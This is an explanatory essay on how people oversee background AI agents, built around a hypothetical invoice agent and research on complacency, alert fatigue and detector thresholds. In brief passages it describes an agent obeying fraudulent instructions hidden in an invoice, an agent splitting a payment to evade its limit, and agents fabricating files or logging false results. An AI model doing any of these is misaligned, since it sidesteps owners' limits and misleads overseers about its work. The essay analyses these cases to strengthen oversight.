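# Invisible reliability versus visible oversight in background AI agents

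## What background agents are and why their oversight is hard

A background agent is an AI system that acts through software tools without anyone prompting it each time or watching it work. Its owner sets it up once, gives it access to some accounts and turns to other work. The agent then answers mail, updates records or pays bills when an event triggers it or at set times. Software companies also call these systems "ambient agents" or "always-on agents". A chatbot, by contrast, acts only when someone types a message, and that person is usually still at the screen when the answer comes.

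This difference affects oversight, which is people's ability to notice what an agent does, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. Chatbot users oversee the chatbot almost without trying, because they read the answers they asked for, but a background agent can do its job without anyone reading anything.

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, offered an early definition. In *Introducing ambient agents*, Chase (2025) described agents that respond to a stream of events, can handle several at once, and contact their owner only when they detect something important or need an answer. By the end of 2026, such agents were ordinary consumer and office software. OpenAI launched its Dots in September, each with its own cloud computer and access to more than 4,000 apps (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). In December the company extended them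 to its cheaper Plus subscription, and according to Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, it will turn them on by default for enterprise customers on January 13. Google's Gemini Spark does background work in Gmail, Docs and Sheets for paying subscribers (Kanchwala, *Google Rolls Out Gemini Spark In India*).

*Building always-on agents* (2026), a developers' guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives two reasons for the revival. Newer models better understand what a user wants and when to check in, and long tasks have become much cheaper. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model cost 78% less per solved task than its predecessor, compared with 40% less on typical workloads.

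### One run of an invoice agent

A hypothetical company receives 200 supplier invoices a day and uses a background agent to process them. (Riley lists invoice processing among the jobs that OpenAI tried out internally.) Each invoice takes about ten actions, such as opening the attachment, finding the purchase order, comparing the amounts, choosing an account code and scheduling the payment. The agent therefore takes about 2,000 actions a day, and it gets one in 1,000 wrong.

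This agent is asleep for most of the day, meaning that no model is running and the company isn't paying for one. Anthropic calls each stretch of work a run. A run begins with an event, in this case an email from a supplier with an invoice attached. The event opens a session, which is the transcript of that run's messages and tool calls. A large language model, the text-producing program at the core of the agent, reads the company's instructions, the event and any notes from earlier runs. It responds with a tool call, a line of structured text that might request the details of order 4471. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the transcript. The model then reads the longer transcript and writes the next call. This repeats until the bill is recorded in the ledger and the model has no more calls to make. The agent then saves information about what happened and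 goes back to sleep.

A background agent runs on the same loop as an agent that a programmer sits and watches, but the software around the loop has to preserve its work between runs. *Long-running agents*, a developer guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes agents as "durable identities, not always-on processes", meaning that the stored data persists while the program that uses it stops and restarts.

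Runs can also start on a schedule. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a small computer that wakes five times a day and starts a session of Anthropic's coding agent, which works through eight code repositories. The agent repairs failing tests, builds features that Holloran requested the night before, and submits the results as proposed changes. Holloran reviews and merges them before they take effect, and the next run starts from the merged code. The invoice agent has no such reviewer unless the company assigns one, and payments leave the bank with or without a review.

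### The five parts, and what a person sees of them

Anthropic divides the machinery around the loop into five parts: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

The event inbox is a durable list, usually a database table, to which each source writes its events and from which a background program picks them up one at a time. If sources called the agent directly, two invoices arriving together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an invoice. The list can also track each event's status and filter out duplicates. But it is a tool for engineers, and the bookkeeper whose invoices pass through it cannot see it unless someone builds a page to display it. Even that page would not show an invoice that never reached the list, so the company may learn of it only when the supplier calls to ask for payment.

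Timers wake the agent when nothing has arrived from outside, for instance to prepare the Friday payments. The owner set the schedule but cannot see whether the timer fired. Cloudflare warns that timers held only in working memory, unlike schedules, do not survive a restart of the software, so an ordinary restart can stop a carelessly designed agent from waking.

Memory is the information an agent keeps from one run to the next. The invoice agent's memory might hold a note that one haulier's bills belong under freight. A wrong note can affect more runs than a wrong action, because every later run that reads it may repeat the mistake. A person can find the note by opening the memory, but the agent can write it without changing anything on anyone's screen.

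Permissions determine what a background agent may access, and they are the first point at which a person may be involved. Because permissions have to work while the owner is away, the software holds the keys. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, for example, describes scheduled runs and vaults for settings that commonly include passwords and access keys. The owner sees the permissions at work when an approval prompt appears, which lets the owner allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. But in some products, including the agent in xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, an automatic review lets many actions run without a prompt.

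The outbox holds the agent's messages to its user and is the only part meant to reach a person. Chase sorted these messages into three patterns: notifying the user of something the agent has no power to handle, asking a question when it lacks information, and submitting an action for review. LangChain first sent them through the workplace chat program Slack, found that unanswered ones piled up and got lost, and built a separate screen for them. But the agent writes the messages, so a report such as "198 invoices processed, 2 queries" is its own account of its work.

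Some products let users watch the work itself. Riley notes that users can open a Dot's cloud computer at any time to see what it is doing, and Ortiz describes a new activity view where they can monitor, stop or redirect background tasks. These features mainly help people who already have a reason to look, and an agent that is working badly can be as quiet as one that is working well. An afternoon without messages might mean that no invoices came in, that the inbox has crashed, or that the agent has booked forty invoices to the wrong account without flagging any uncertainty.

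### Calm is different from hidden

The wish for software that needs no attention is older than background agents. Work that began with wall-sized displays at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in the late 1980s led to what *The origins of ubiquitous computing research at PARC in the late 1980s* (Weiser, Gold and Brown) calls "calm computing". In *The Computer for the 21st Century*, Weiser (1991) wrote, "The most profound technologies are those that disappear." He meant a psychological disappearance. People stop being aware of something once they have learned it well enough, as when a passer-by takes in a street sign without noticing the act of reading. His other example was the electric motor. A factory once had a single engine that drove every machine through shafts and pulleys, but by 1991 the manual of a typical car listed twenty-two motors, and a driver would gain nothing by trying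 to notice each one start.

An invoice agent is less safe to ignore than a wiper motor. A driver can ignore the motor because its failure will be obvious the next time it rains, but a bill that the agent books to the wrong account looks like any other bill.

Five years later, Weiser and Brown (1996), in *The Coming Age of Calm Technology*, worked out what a technology must do for people to ignore it safely. They used "periphery" for "what we are attuned to without attending to explicitly". A driver pays attention to the road or a passenger, not the engine's noise, but notices an unusual noise at once. Calm technology, in their account, moves easily from the periphery to the centre of attention and back. The periphery lets people keep track of far more than they could if everything demanded notice, and they can take control of something by bringing it back to the centre.

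Their best-known example was the artist Natalie Jeremijenko's Dangling String, eight feet of plastic hanging from a small motor in a corridor ceiling at PARC. The motor was wired to a network cable and twitched with each passing bit of data. The string twitched every few seconds when the network was quiet and whirled when it was busy, so people in nearby offices could hear the state of the network without looking up.

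So calm depends on a signal. A driver can notice a change in the engine's noise only if the engine makes noise all the time and the driver is within earshot. Hidden technology sends no such signal, and a background agent on a distant server is hidden by default. Someone could give the agent an equivalent of the Dangling String, such as a small display of invoices handled and money paid out. This would make a stalled inbox or a doubled payment run hard to miss, but it wouldn't reveal a single bill entered as 1,450 instead of 1,540. The Dangling String likewise showed the amount of traffic but not its contents.

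*The World is Not a Desktop*, Weiser's 1994 essay, placed research on agents in the domain of "conscious interaction" and contrasted it with "good, invisible, tools". Background agents combine what the essay separated, because they exercise judgement on someone's behalf and do it out of sight.

### What a notice costs and what silence costs

Each notice an agent sends uses some of the attention the agent is meant to save, but withholding a notice lengthens the time a fault can run. Better design can ease this conflict, though the invoice agent's numbers show how large it is.

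Suppose a clerk needs half a minute to judge one action. Checking all 2,000 would take 1,000 minutes a day, or nearly seventeen hours, which is enough work for two people. That is five minutes per invoice, roughly as long as it might take to enter the invoice by hand. If nobody checks until the accounts close at the end of the month, two wrong actions a day add up to about forty over twenty working days. The detection delay, measured from the faulty action to the moment someone notices it, is then a month for the oldest error.

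The company needs a rule between these extremes for when to interrupt. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey of always-on assistants such as smart glasses and software copilots, organises the field around the rule that an assistant should intervene if and only if the expected benefit of acting exceeds the expected cost of interrupting. The same rule can apply to notices meant for oversight. If *p* is the chance that an action is faulty, *L* the loss that catching it would prevent and *c* the cost of the clerk's time, a notice is worth sending when *p* × *L* > *c*. At $30 an hour, half a minute of the clerk's time costs 25 cents. If *p* is one in 1,000, a notice is worth sending only if catching the fault would prevent a loss of more than $250. This assumes that the clerk spots every fault they are shown.

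Notices are more useful if the agent sends them only about actions that are more likely than average to be wrong. Most designs rely on this selection, and Chase adds that developers can require approval for plainly dangerous actions, which helps as long as these are few and easy to recognise in advance. For all other actions, the agent decides which ones to flag, using the same judgement that oversight is supposed to check. It can ask which purchase order applies when it finds two for one invoice, but if it misreads a figure and has no sign of the mistake, it sends no notice.

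No one has a good measure of whether a given interruption was worth it. One review found that research from 1999 to 2017 rigorously modelled how disruptive interruptions are, but had no capable assistants to apply the models to. Recent work on proactive agents has such assistants but has only partly rediscovered the problem. Mobile health apps can learn good timing by varying their prompts at random and measuring an agreed health outcome, but general assistance has no such agreed outcome.

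People have begun to joke about agents not notifying them. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) proposed "my AI agent didn't flag this for me" as the successor to "the dog ate my homework", and Chase had already told neglected correspondents to blame the email agent. The sender of an unanswered email usually writes again, but no one notices a wrong account code until someone checks.

### Single errors, drift and misbehaviour

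Oversight of the invoice agent has to catch three kinds of faults, and a method that works well for one kind can be nearly useless for another.

A single error is one faulty action, such as transposing the digits in a bill, that has no bearing on the next. The rate of one in 1,000 for these errors is the agent's base rate, the share of all its actions that are faulty before any detector has checked them. If the errors are independent, about one invoice in a hundred contains one, and about one working day in seven has none (0.999 to the power of 2,000 is 0.135). Someone who knows the right answer can recognise a single error from that action alone, but only if they check that one out of the 2,000.

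Drift is a gradual or unannounced change in how the agent behaves on the same kind of work. It can happen because the vendor replaced the model, or because notes built up in the agent's memory until they changed a decision. For example, the agent might start booking delivery charges under general supplies. Each booking is defensible on its own, so a reviewer would notice the change only by comparing this month's bookings with last month's. Drift can also change the error rate. If the rate doubled, the company would average four wrong actions a day instead of two, but even at the old rate, a day with four or more happens about once every week and a half. Even a clerk who found every error would need to see more than one bad day to be sure the rate had risen.

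Misbehaviour is an action that the agent's owner did not authorise and would not have authorised. For example, an agent might follow a line of text that a fraudster has hidden in an invoice, asking for payment to a new bank account. Or it might split a bill that exceeds its payment limit into two payments that fit. In the second case, the supplier receives the right sum on the right day, so a reviewer who checks only the amounts will find nothing wrong. The reviewer has to know what the limit was for to see the fault. The base rate of errors doesn't indicate how often misbehaviour happens, and one diverted payment can cost more than a year's worth of transposed digits.

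When a payment goes to the wrong account, the clerk often cannot tell from that payment alone whether it is a single slip, the latest of sixty payments that went the same way since a model update, or the work of a fraudster who has another invoice in the queue. A slip only needs correcting. The other two require going back through the records, and if it is fraud, someone should stop the agent first.

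## How attention fades when a system rarely fails

The break-even calculation for the invoice agent assumed a clerk who spots every fault they are shown. Real clerks miss some, and they miss more when faults are rare. They also check a system less often when it has worked well so far. Psychologists call it automation complacency when people check a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Most of the evidence comes from cockpits, control rooms and X-ray screens, and much of it is decades older than AI agents.

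### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described what happens to operators of industrial plants and aircraft when machines take over the routine work. Designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at watching, and that a person who only watches loses the skill to take over.

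Laboratory studies of vigilance, such as those Mackworth reported in 1950, found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators copy readings into a log to keep them alert, but Bainbridge commented that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

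Operators lose their timing without practice, so a former expert who takes the controls after months of monitoring may make the process oscillate. They also find it harder to recall knowledge they don't use. An operator needs to understand what the plant is doing right now, and manual operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to work that out. Someone who answers a sudden alarm has no time for that. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. The same could happen at the invoice company. A clerk who booked bills for ten years knows which haulier always charges for fuel separately, but a clerk hired after the agent arrived has only the agent's bookings to learn from.

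Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it decides faster or better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. Nobody can do that in real time, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The invoice clerk is somewhat better off, because a booking stays in the ledger and the clerk can look it up later, though this takes five minutes per invoice.

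Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to contain. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but a bill on the wrong account code is easy to miss.

### What the flight simulator showed

Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

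The experimenters varied the share of malfunctions that the routine detected. For some participants this share stayed constant, either high or low, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes under automation, people with the constant routine detected substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changeable one. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so predictability seems to matter as well as reliability.

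*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017), a review of this research, reports that participants caught over 70% of malfunctions when they monitored by hand. They caught far fewer when the routine did the monitoring and they had the other two tasks to do.

The experimenters also removed the tracking and fuel tasks, so that participants had only the automated monitoring to supervise. Participants then detected failures very well, regardless of how reliable the routine was. People could evidently see the failures but missed them when they had other tasks to do.

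Researchers now describe complacency mainly as a shift of attention towards the work that a person still does by hand. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) summarises eye-tracking studies which found that people who missed automation failures had looked less at the relevant part of the screen, and that moving the display to the centre did not solve the problem. Both experts and novices are susceptible. Gouraud and colleagues' review describes an Eastern Airlines plane that crashed in clear weather after its crew concentrated on a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending.

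Merritt and colleagues note that looking away from a reliable machine can be rational because the time is often better spent elsewhere. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. Some researchers instead compare how often a person checks the machine with how often they should, but someone must first work out the right rate.

Failures in real systems can be much rarer than in these simulations. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had people watch for a single failure in a half-hour session, and they were less likely to catch it when it came late than when it came early.

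Boredom is a separate problem that may have little to do with reliability. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, had 16 people supervise an autopilot that steered around obstacles. One version chose the wrong side in 40% of encounters and the other in 7%. Participants trusted the safer version more and found it less demanding, but their minds wandered to unrelated things about equally often with both, although the experimenters had expected more daydreaming with the safer one. Unrelated thoughts rose over time with both versions, from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect of reliability, and even the safer autopilot failed five times in under an hour.

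### Rare faults are easier to miss

Even if the clerk reads every invoice, research on visual search suggests that they will still miss some faults. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in a simulated baggage-screening task and varied how often a target was present. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

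Missing a rare error in finished work differs from missing a signal on a gauge. In vigilance experiments the signal is brief, and a person who looks away misses it. In screening, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, the image stays until the person chooses to move on. A finished invoice also stays in view, so nothing forces the clerk checking it to hurry. But people who rarely find anything get into the habit of answering "nothing there", and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how this habit can speed up the answer until it comes before the searcher has found the target. Attention also plays a part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked the thoughts of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and traced most misses of the rarer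 targets to mind wandering.

Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for road hazards. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only remedy that raised detection was bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. It also made people report more targets that weren't there.

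The invoice agent gets about one invoice in a hundred wrong, which matches the rarest condition in the 2005 experiment. If the clerk missed 30% of the faulty invoices, about 12 of the month's 40 would get through even though the clerk had read them all. Allowing for missed faults also changes the break-even sum. A check is now worth making when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, where *d* is the chance that the clerk recognises a fault on seeing it. At *d* = 0.7, the loss that a check must be able to prevent rises from $250 to about $357. The 30% is only a rough guide, since looking for a weapon in a bag is different from looking for a wrong account code. A code can be in full view and still look right to someone who doesn't know the supplier.

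### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

A clerk who has stopped checking could, in principle, start again. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that extended use of AI wears away the abilities oversight depends on.

They argue that an agent produces reasoning, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, so its overseer falls back on shortcuts. The overseer then weighs evidence and practises the underlying work less often, loses skill at both, and approves more readily. They also argue that if developers treat those approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the agent will tend to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next approval easier still.

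Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu that found these shortcuts among experienced developers who oversee coding agents. The developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other developers have written about how dull it is to supervise an agent and how they stop paying attention to what they approve.

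The evidence for lasting skill loss comes mostly from research on older automation, including Bainbridge's paper, and on people who use chatbots and similar tools. The latter includes early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay with help is different from supervising an agent, and a brain measurement taken during writing doesn't show that people have become worse at catching errors. A direct test would measure how many agent errors the same people catch before and after months of oversight.

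Mitchell and colleagues infer from related findings that the training loop is possible. For example, users prefer models that flatter them, and agents have concealed failures by fabricating files. Developers could break the loop by checking approvals against an independent measure of whether the work was correct.

Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while keeping track of a multi-step plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They make a good case that overseeing an agent is harder than evaluating search results, but they leave open whether people get better at it with practice.

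### Experienced users interrupt more often

In one large set of records, experienced users intervened more often than new ones, which suggests that oversight does not simply decay with use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But new users interrupted the agent in only 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users (a turn is the stretch from when the agent starts working to when it stops).

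Anthropic explains the figures as a change in how people oversee the agent. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps with a better instinct for when that is. This is plausible, but the figures would look much the same if experienced users were no better at noticing faults. Users who have switched off approvals can no longer refuse an action at a prompt, so some of their extra interruptions may replace refusals. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings push beginners towards approving each action.

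Many interruptions are not caused by a fault. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help.

Anthropic counted interruptions but not the faults that users missed. If 32% of experienced users' interruptions also supplied context or corrections, and each of these dealt with a real fault, those users would be catching a fault in about 3% of turns. That would be excellent monitoring if 4% of turns contained a fault, but if 15% did, they would be missing four faults out of five. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff may have watched just as closely and found less to correct.

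Independent data suggest that interruptions are a small part of what users do. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding-agent sessions, interruptions made up 3.5% to 5.2% of turns in Claude Code. Users more often waited for the agent to finish and then asked for a correction, which they did after roughly 46% of prompts. These users were clearly engaged, but they were at their keyboards looking at work they had just requested, and their corrections cover only the problems they noticed.

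Anthropic also points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it, test it and compare versions before release. The company expects the move away from approvals to be slower, or to take a different form, in fields where checking the work takes the same expertise as doing it. For example, checking which account an unusual bill belongs in takes the same expertise as choosing the account.

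### Experiments that count the misses

To count the agent errors people miss, an experimenter has to know where the errors are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment that exposed the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect and still passed the checks. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

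Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They had little sense of which ones they had missed, and rated their confidence four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 failures.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some further checking of their own, such as running an example or asking the agent to look over its work, so idleness was not the cause. In 23 cases, though, the checking was too general to find anything in particular. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and didn't recognise what it meant.

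Programmers who were more skilled in the language fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which counts against the hopeful reading of Anthropic's figures, that people learn when to step in by using agents. The results fit Bainbridge's view that supervisors need to be good at the work itself.

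The experiment also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Feedback had a clearer benefit. After participants saw, halfway through, how their first three solutions had done, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence hardly changed. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

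These participants had far more reason to be suspicious than the invoice clerk, because a third of their tasks contained a silent defect and another third failed openly. If the low-prevalence effect applies to this kind of work, a reviewer who meets one fault in a hundred invoices would do worse than 39% on equally difficult faults. But difficulty matters a great deal, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. One participant also said the tasks felt low-stakes and they would have checked more on something serious.

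Agents that operate a web browser pose similar problems. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants used an agent to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong result. A participant ordering a pizza believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, when the cart held only two. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. This supports Mitchell and colleagues' doubt that better explanations alone will solve the problem.

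A person who works alongside several agents may catch only a small part of what goes wrong. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments run by a human and a team of AI agents. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the subordinate agents introduced. These figures depend on how the team divided its work as well as on how alert the human was, because the human could not find an error that another agent had already caught. The agents often diagnosed problems through code and logs, while the human checked whether results made physical sense.

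In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more likely to agree that they approved code they did not fully understand.

### When nobody is watching in the first place

Nobody watches an invoice agent for half an hour, so the decline in attention that sets in after 20 minutes of watching doesn't apply. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) lists six products, out of 30, whose agents start on an event such as a new email and work without human involvement until the task is done. The agents' owners spend the day on other things. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants were also busy with other things when they missed failures, but unlike these owners, they had the gauges in front of them.

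Whether anyone opens a background agent's records depends partly on what they find there. Suppose the clerk reads 20 of each day's 200 invoices, which takes 100 minutes and costs $50. If one invoice in a hundred is faulty and the clerk misses 30% of faults, the clerk finds one about every seven working days (20 × 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.14 a day), at a cost of about $357 per fault found. Now suppose the vendor supplies a model that makes a tenth as many errors. The clerk then finds a fault about every 71 working days, or more than three months apart, and finding each one costs about $3,570. Most managers would then assign the clerk to other work.

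A company may well be right to stop having a clerk check for transposed digits once they have become rare. But the clerk's reading was also a check on misbehaviour, which need not become rarer when errors do. A company that stops the reading also stops looking for fraud, and it would find no reason in the agent's ordinary record to start again.

The clerk also loses practice. After a year without booking invoices, they may open the ledger to investigate a complaint and no longer know which entries are odd. If Dissanayake and colleagues' results carry over to accounts, a year of the agent's daily summaries won't make up for the lost practice.

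A background agent sometimes fails visibly, as when a supplier calls about an unpaid bill. The owner will then probably read everything for a while. In the coding experiment, people seemed to lose that extra care after a single task that went well. The invoice agent completes about a hundred invoices between faulty ones.

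## Alerts and why people stop acting on them

With alerts, software checks every action and contacts the clerk only when something looks wrong, so the clerk doesn't have to read a hundred invoices to find the faulty one. But if most alerts are pointless, the clerk may start to dismiss them all. Alert fatigue is the decline in people's response to alerts as the alerts become numerous, repetitive or mostly false. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where record systems log each warning about a drug or an overdue test and what the doctor did next.

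### Why most alerts about rare faults are false

Behind every alert is a detector that sorts actions into suspicious and unsuspicious ones. For the invoice agent, it might be a simple rule (the amount differs from the purchase order) or a second AI model. Its hit rate, *h*, is the share of faulty actions that trigger an alert. Its false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of sound actions that trigger one. The clerk wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that the alert on the screen points to a real fault. This is the positive predictive value, and it also depends on the base rate, *b*:

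positive predictive value = (*h* × *b*) ÷ (*h* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The first part counts the real faults that trigger alerts, and the part after the division sign counts all alerts, real and false.

Suppose the company's detector flags 95% of faulty actions and 2% of sound ones. The agent's two faulty actions a day produce 1.9 alerts on average, and its 1,998 sound ones produce about 40. The clerk therefore gets about 42 alerts a day, and fewer than 5% of them are for faulty actions.

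The detector isn't especially bad, but sound actions outnumber faulty ones by 999 to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces far more false alerts than real ones. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate has to be about as low as the share of actions that are faulty, which is 0.1%. If the company could cut false alarms to that rate and still catch 95% of faults, the clerk would get about four alerts a day, and 49% of them would be real.

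That would take a better detector. It is easier to raise the existing detector's alert threshold, but it would then miss more faulty actions. To estimate how many more, suppose that the detector gives each action a suspicion score, and that the scores of sound and faulty actions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The starting figures of 95% and 2% determine how far apart the curves are, and from that distance we can calculate the share of faulty actions the detector would miss at any higher threshold.

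| Threshold | False alarm rate | Hit rate | Alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real | Faults missed per month, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 95% | 42 | 4.5% | 2 |
| Medium | 0.1% | 73% | 3.5 | 42% | 11 |
| High | 0.01% | 49% | 1.2 | 83% | 20 |

At the high threshold, the clerk can trust most alerts, but half of the faults never trigger one.

The low threshold is a good choice if we consider only the clerk's time. At half a minute each, 42 alerts take 21 minutes a day and cost about $10.50. If the clerk recognises 70% of the faults they see, each fault found costs about $8, compared with $357 when the clerk reads invoices at random. The medium threshold would remove 38 of these alerts a day, but the clerk would miss about one more fault every three days. Finding each of those extra faults costs roughly $31, which is worth paying if a typical fault does more than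 $31 of damage. But this calculation depends on the clerk reading the fortieth alert of the day as carefully as the first, every day.

### Whether to interrupt now or wait

The break-even rule for notices compared telling the clerk about a fault with never telling them, but in practice the clerk may find out later anyway. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a 1999 paper (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013), extends the rule to include the delay before the clerk finds out.

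Their main example was email. People check their messages periodically without prompting, so an alert's only value is the loss it prevents by delivering the news sooner. If *r* is the expected loss per hour of delay, *T* the hours until the person would have looked anyway, and *C* the expected cost of interrupting, the software should alert when *r* × *T*, the expected loss from not alerting, is greater than *C*.

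Both sides of the rule are estimates. Horvitz and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate a message's urgency from its text and header. To estimate how disruptive an interruption would be, they proposed inferring what the person was probably doing from their calendar, the sounds in their office, and their keyboard and mouse use. An interruption would be more disruptive during focused writing, for example, than during idle browsing.

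The loss from waiting can jump at a deadline. Horvitz and colleagues point out that a message about a meeting loses much of its value once the meeting is over, and the same is true of an alert about a payment once the money has left the bank. Suppose the detector flags a $10,000 payment that will leave at noon, and the clerk normally opens the list of alerts at four. If the alert has a 4.5% chance of being real and the money can't be recovered, waiting costs an expected $450, so the software should interrupt. If it flags a doubtful account code instead, waiting until four costs nothing, because the clerk can correct the code at any time before the accounts close.

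The less urgent alerts can then go into one batch. Horvitz and colleagues add up the value of all the messages in a batch and subtract the disruption from one somewhat longer interruption. Forty doubtful account codes might together justify an interruption even if none would alone.

But the rule treats each decision separately. It includes an alert's immediate burden on the person, but not its effect on how they respond to the next one. If the clerk ignores the forty-first alert because the previous forty were false alarms, each false alarm did more harm than the rule accounts for.

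### More alerts, fewer responses

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) is one of the larger attempts to measure this effect. It covers about 1.6 million alerts received by 112 primary care clinicians over three and a half years at a network of health centres in and around New York. Most were reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccine or a diabetes test, that usually appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record. The rest warned about drug allergies and interactions between drugs.

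The researchers tested two explanations for alert fatigue. Under cognitive overload, people receive more information than they can sort through, and useful alerts get lost among useless ones. Under desensitisation, people get used to a particular alert and respond to it less over time. A hospital with an overload problem should remove uninformative alerts, while one with a desensitisation problem should retire old alerts or change how they look.

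The results mostly supported overload as the explanation. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. This is a relative drop, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same alert to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. More than a quarter of reminders were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, so busyness was not the cause.

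These figures come from comparing clinicians with one another, so they don't show what would happen if a hospital removed one reminder. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which fits poorly with the idea that every extra alert does harm. Ancker and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had patients on many medicines, though the researchers could not measure this.

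Fatigue may not explain the effect of repeated reminders either. Clinicians who had rejected a reminder once rejected later copies 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it the first time. A doctor who has already decided that a patient doesn't need a test is being consistent rather than careless when they dismiss the reminder again, although the repeat still takes up their time.

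### Do people get used to an alert?

Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by looking at six reminders that the health centres introduced during the study. If clinicians got used to the reminders, acceptance should have peaked early and then dropped. Only the flu vaccination reminder followed this pattern, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on.

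Six reminders are few, and a typical clinician received more than 4,000 a year. Clinicians may already have had a habit of dismissing pop-ups and applied it to new ones from the first day, which would leave little further decline to observe.

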